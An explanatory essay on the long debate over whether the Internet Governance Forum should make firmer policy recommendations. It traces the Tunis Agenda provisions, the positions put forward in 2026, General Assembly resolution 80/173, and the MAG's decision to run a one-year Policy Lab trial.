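The IGF has been allowed to make recommendations since 2005, but the forum as a whole has never agreed on how to make them. The people closest to it still disagree about whether it should make any. In 2026 they reached a compromise in which the forum will try to produce outputs that are easier to act on but still won't negotiate anything.

### What the Tunis Agenda allows

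The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) gave the IGF twelve tasks in paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda. The seventh, usually cited as paragraph 72(g), is to spot emerging issues, alert the relevant bodies and the public to them "and, where appropriate, make recommendations". Paragraph 77 limits the IGF to "a neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process" with "no oversight function".

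People who want firmer outputs cite paragraph 72(g), and people who fear them cite paragraph 77. Both can do so honestly, because the paragraphs don't conflict. Recommendations aren't binding, so the IGF could issue them regularly without breaching paragraph 77. BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's paragraph 72 and the forum that could not decide* describes the two paragraphs as an exchange in which the forum got a very wide range of subjects but very weak tools.

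The summit did not define "where appropriate", or settle who would decide and in whose name the IGF would speak. It also did not explicitly forbid negotiation. Kleinwächter infers a "ban on negotiation" from "non-binding" and from the summit's description of the IGF as a forum for "policy dialogue". This is a fair reading, and twenty years of practice support it. But diplomats routinely negotiate non-binding texts, so the Tunis Agenda settles less than either side suggests.

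The argument is also old. In 2012 the UN working group on IGF improvements recommended that the forum choose policy questions in advance and publish messages showing where opinions on them converged and diverged. In 2019 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed an "IGF Plus", with a "Policy Incubator" that would look for gaps in regulation and put proposals to the bodies able to fill them. At the Kyoto meeting in 2023, according to the IGF's Summary Report, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf told participants that they had described the internet they wanted and "now must focus on how to get there". The Messages follow the short format proposed in 2012 but, on AI at least, have mostly left out the disagreements.

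### The positions in 2026

Most of the current proposals come from the webinar on IGF strategy in April 2026. In the most specific one, Jordan Carter, who works for the organisation that runs Australia's .au domain, wants the IGF to test a voluntary process for developing recommendations on one or two topics a year. National and regional IGFs and the forum's working groups would supply the material, and the MAG and the Secretariat would turn it into a short brief for decision-makers. The brief would explain the options and their trade-offs and, in some cases, recommend an option. Carter suggested starting with one concrete question, such as age limits for social media, and tying the result to the policy decisions that follow.

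Cassa and Esterhuysen adopt much of this plan but add that their briefs "need not claim consensus", because the value may lie in collecting different views of the same question. They also suggest that the MAG spend two or three years on one or two issues, each linked to a real decision. The IGF could then ask the intended readers whether they had received and used the documents.

Craig Stanley-Adamson of the British government wants clearer and more actionable outcomes, but not formal decisions or recommendations. That distinction is hard to maintain, because an outcome that someone can act on has to identify who should do what, which is more or less what a recommendation is. The IGF's October 2025 report on carrying out the summit's goals already calls the Lillestrøm Messages "a set of actionable recommendations". The British position makes most sense if the important word is "formal", since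 a government can welcome practical suggestions and still not want a text adopted in the forum's name that others could later cite as something it had agreed to.

David Souter, a specialist in technology and development who gave the webinar's keynote, asked how much the IGF affects thinking in major governments, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization or the boardrooms of large technology companies. He said the forum works in a "competitive marketplace for ideas and influence", where decision-makers already have plenty of well-researched material from better-funded sources. If Souter is right, replacing "could" with "should" in the Messages will achieve very little until the IGF produces something that people outside its community want to read.

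### Would firmer recommendations end open discussion?

The main argument against firmer recommendations is that people speak freely at the IGF because nothing they say becomes an agreed text. If the wording mattered, governments and companies would send people with instructions to defend it. Organisers might also avoid subjects on which people could not agree. The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, has a clear interest in preventing this because it values the forum as one of the few places where people with different views can openly discuss internet shutdowns, censorship and the lack of corporate accountability (APC, 2026).

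The UN's 20-year review of the summit provides the best recent evidence of how negotiation changes a text. It ended in December 2025 with the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), better known as resolution 80/173. According to GPD's *WSIS+20* (2025), an account by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, the G77 group of developing countries wanted stronger commitments on AI training and technology transfer. The European Union and others preferred to keep to the approach already agreed in the Global Digital Compact, and the final text mostly takes that approach.

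The negotiators therefore gave up some ambition, but the paragraph they agreed on is more precise than almost any of the Messages on AI. In it, the UN General Assembly asks a named UN working group to map the training that UN bodies already offer, find the gaps, and report to a named meeting in 2026. Anyone can check whether the group did so. Governments also agreed on a sentence in favour of refraining from internet shutdowns, the kind of subject negotiators might be expected to drop. So negotiated text is not always vague. The stronger objection to negotiation is that it takes a long time and leaves the final wording to governments.

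A mixed group can also agree on a text. Gibson (2026), in *Global dialogue shapes unified digital policy priorities*, reports that governments, companies, academics, civil society and technical experts adopted a set of "Opinions" at a three-day forum in the Bahamas in September 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, organised the forum. This example does not show whether people spoke as freely there as they do at the IGF.

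Supporters of firmer recommendations answer the main objection in part by saying that the recommendations would be voluntary. This reply is weak on its own, because people fight over the wording of any text they expect others to quote. Most General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, and governments still spend months on them. The same would happen at the IGF if its recommendations had real influence.

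The other reply, that a recommendation can record disagreement, is much better. A brief on age limits for social media might compare a legal minimum age, age checks by app stores, and design rules with no age limit. It could explain who supports each option and what it would cost. Nobody would have to block a sentence to avoid appearing to agree with it, and a legislator would learn more than from a call for balance. Participants could still argue about whether the brief described each position fairly, but accuracy is easier to settle than what everyone should want.

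A separate problem is who would take part. Cassa and Esterhuysen warn that power is unequal between and within the groups at the IGF, and that the interests of large technology companies and their home governments are converging. A voluntary process could make this worse, because a large AI company can assign staff to a drafting group for a year and a small charity in Malawi probably cannot. Carter accepts that organisers would need to bring in people from outside the IGF.

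Naming the people who wrote each brief would also help. In *Shaping What Comes Next*, Knodel (2026) argues that a statement on encrypted messaging by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of internet engineers, was credible because of who was on the board, not because the board had any power. An IGF brief could earn trust in the same way, but only if readers knew who had written it, and the Messages don't include this information.

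### Does anyone use the Messages?

There is little evidence that the Messages are used. The most official sign of use is in the preamble to resolution 80/173, where governments say they are building on the outcomes of the 2025 IGF in Norway. The same sentence also lists a report by a UN commission, another summit-related forum and consultations by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. It does not name the Messages or identify any point taken from them.

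The similar content is also weak evidence that the Messages influenced the resolution. Both the resolution and recent Messages support open AI systems and better access to AI for poorer countries. The Global Digital Compact also covers international cooperation on AI, and many governments were already asking for help with training and computing power, so the similarity could easily have arisen even if no one in New York had read the Lillestrøm Messages.

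In its October 2025 report, the IGF expected the Messages to inform the 20-year review, but it gave no example of a law, policy or government decision that had drawn on one. In the foreword to the earlier Kyoto Summary Report, Li Junhua of DESA expected that meeting's outcomes to provide useful material for the Global Digital Compact. To show that they did, someone would need to trace a passage in the compact back to Kyoto and rule out other sources.

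Cassa and Esterhuysen describe existing evaluations of the IGF as ad hoc. The studies use different methods and indicators, and some "come across as promotional material". Cassa and Esterhuysen want an independent assessment that covers what people outside the IGF know about it and need from it. This would be a better test than another survey of participants, who have already decided that the forum is worth attending.

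The Messages may still have influence despite the lack of evidence. An official may use one in a briefing without citing it, and a delegate may take home an idea from a session that never appears in the Messages. But the lack of evidence weakens both sides' arguments. Supporters of firmer Messages cannot show that vague wording stops decision-makers from using them, because many decision-makers may never have heard of the Messages. Opponents are defending a format with few proven results.

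### The Policy Network on AI as a test case

The IGF already has groups that make recommendations. One of them, the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, began work in 2023. Its first report made recommendations to governments, companies and others on racial and gender bias, AI's effects on the environment, and how to make different AI rules work together. In 2024 the network also took up legal liability and labour.

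These reports did not turn the IGF into a negotiation. People who disagreed with them could ignore them, because the network spoke only for those who took part in it. This is good evidence that small voluntary groups can make recommendations without damaging the wider discussion.

It is much harder to show that anyone acted on the recommendations. The IGF credits its Policy Networks, including the one on AI, with having "advanced concrete policy outcomes", but gives no example of a government or company that followed the AI network's advice. The most tangible result it describes is a set of online repositories for the Policy Network on internet access.

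Other working groups may have done better. Knodel writes that the IGF's cybersecurity group produced work that fed into UN processes, and that participants in discussions on the Global Digital Compact took up the access network's recommendations. These claims are worth following up, but Knodel favours expanding this kind of work and does not identify the relevant passages. Wout de Natris, who is active in an IGF group on internet security, said at the April webinar that few people know about the work done between meetings and that it rarely influences policy.

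The AI network's experience is therefore more useful for addressing the fear about open discussion than for addressing Souter's question about readers, since a document does not gain readers by being called a recommendation. Carter's plan to start from a decision that someone is about to make looks more promising, because the brief would have an intended reader before anyone wrote it.

### How the UN's new AI bodies change the case

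In 2025 the UN set up two bodies whose work partly overlaps with the IGF's. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other groups to discuss policy. In July 2026 the Dialogue met in Geneva, where a representative of APC gave a keynote address during the segment for governments (APC, 2026).

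The panel and the dialogue weaken the case for general recommendations on AI from the IGF. Governments can now get scientific assessments from the panel and discuss AI rules with each other in the dialogue. Paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda also requires the IGF to be "non-duplicative", so opponents of firmer AI recommendations can now argue that these would duplicate the work of the two bodies.

On the other hand, the IGF can now send its work to the two bodies, and it has offered to serve as a platform for both. Kleinwächter argued at the April webinar that the IGF should make itself better known to the new AI forums, since it is the most prominent UN forum on digital governance that is open to every group. A brief on how AI systems perform in African languages, drawn from several national IGFs, could give the dialogue information that diplomats may not have, while another set of general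 principles on ethical AI would add very little.

### What the UN and the IGF decided

In resolution 80/173 the General Assembly neither required firmer recommendations nor ruled them out. It endorsed the Tunis Agenda again and asked for "more substantive outcomes that can achieve greater impact". Its main decisions on the IGF are in paragraphs 99 to 103:

- **Paragraph 99** makes the forum permanent, with a continuing Secretariat.
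- **Paragraph 100** asks the IGF to report its outcomes to relevant UN bodies, and asks those bodies to take them into account.
- **Paragraph 101** calls for a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders".
- **Paragraph 102** asks for stronger work between meetings and more support for national and regional IGFs.
- **Paragraph 103** calls for a stronger Secretariat and a proposal for sustainable funding.

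Paragraph 100 matters most for the Messages because it instructs UN bodies to consider the IGF's outcomes, whatever form those take. The bodies don't have to agree with the outcomes, but the IGF can fairly ask what they did with them. The first major opportunity is the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, to which the General Assembly expects the IGF to contribute. If the Secretariat sends the same kind of Messages as before, they will have a larger audience but be no more reliable.

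Paragraph 101 was a compromise. GPD reports that late in the negotiations governments discussed creating a separate segment for themselves at the IGF, which raised concerns about openness to other groups. A governments-only meeting could easily have started issuing its own statements, which would probably have overshadowed the Messages. The agreed wording includes other groups in the dialogue, but GPD notes that how the dialogue works will depend on how the IGF carries it out.

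DESA then held an expert meeting in New York on 14 and 15 April 2026. The IGF's summary (2026) lists the points on which participants broadly converged. They wanted "more actionable and policy-relevant outputs" from a forum that still does not negotiate. They also wanted measures of the IGF's impact, a more prominent place for the Messages, and clear labels to separate the Secretariat's documents from those written by the community. Carter's voluntary recommendations are not on the list, but this may only mean that the group did not converge on them, since the summary leaves out points without broad support.

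The experts' most concrete idea was a Policy Lab, a small, flexible format for working on one emerging issue and producing a short document with practical options for follow-up. This is close to Carter's proposal but avoids the word "recommendation". The experts suggested a one-year trial. According to the IGF (2026) summary, the MAG agreed at its June meeting in Nairobi to run one, but left the topics and details for later. The MAG wants the labs to look at how emerging technologies affect the internet and its governance, which is a narrower subject than AI as a whole and overlaps less with the UN's new AI bodies.

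The MAG also strongly supported the Government Dialogue, provided that other groups can take part and that it doesn't duplicate existing sessions for ministers. The April experts had suggested adapting those sessions instead of creating a new track. One of their models was a meeting between governments and companies, which Norway helped design in 2025.

The third change is to the work between meetings. CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026) reports that the MAG reviewed more than 60 proposals and approved four Policy Networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. The former Best Practice Forums are now part of these networks. Rajendra Pratap Gupta and Audace Niyonkuru lead the one on AI, and Carter co-leads the one on open digital infrastructure, which may let him try some of his own ideas.

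Limited funding could constrain all of this, because a well-researched brief takes far more staff time than selecting points from session reports. The April experts noted that the UN's regular budget will probably cover only part of the IGF's costs, and most of the money for staff and activities will still come from other sources.

The forum's planned programme is also growing. The Nairobi schedule that the IGF (2026) published on 5 December lists 359 sessions, nearly 100 more than the Lillestrøm programme, in 14 rooms. If they all go ahead, it will be the largest programme since the Messages began. The MAG's June decisions did not include a new method for drafting the Messages, so the Secretariat may have to condense many more sessions in much the same way as before.
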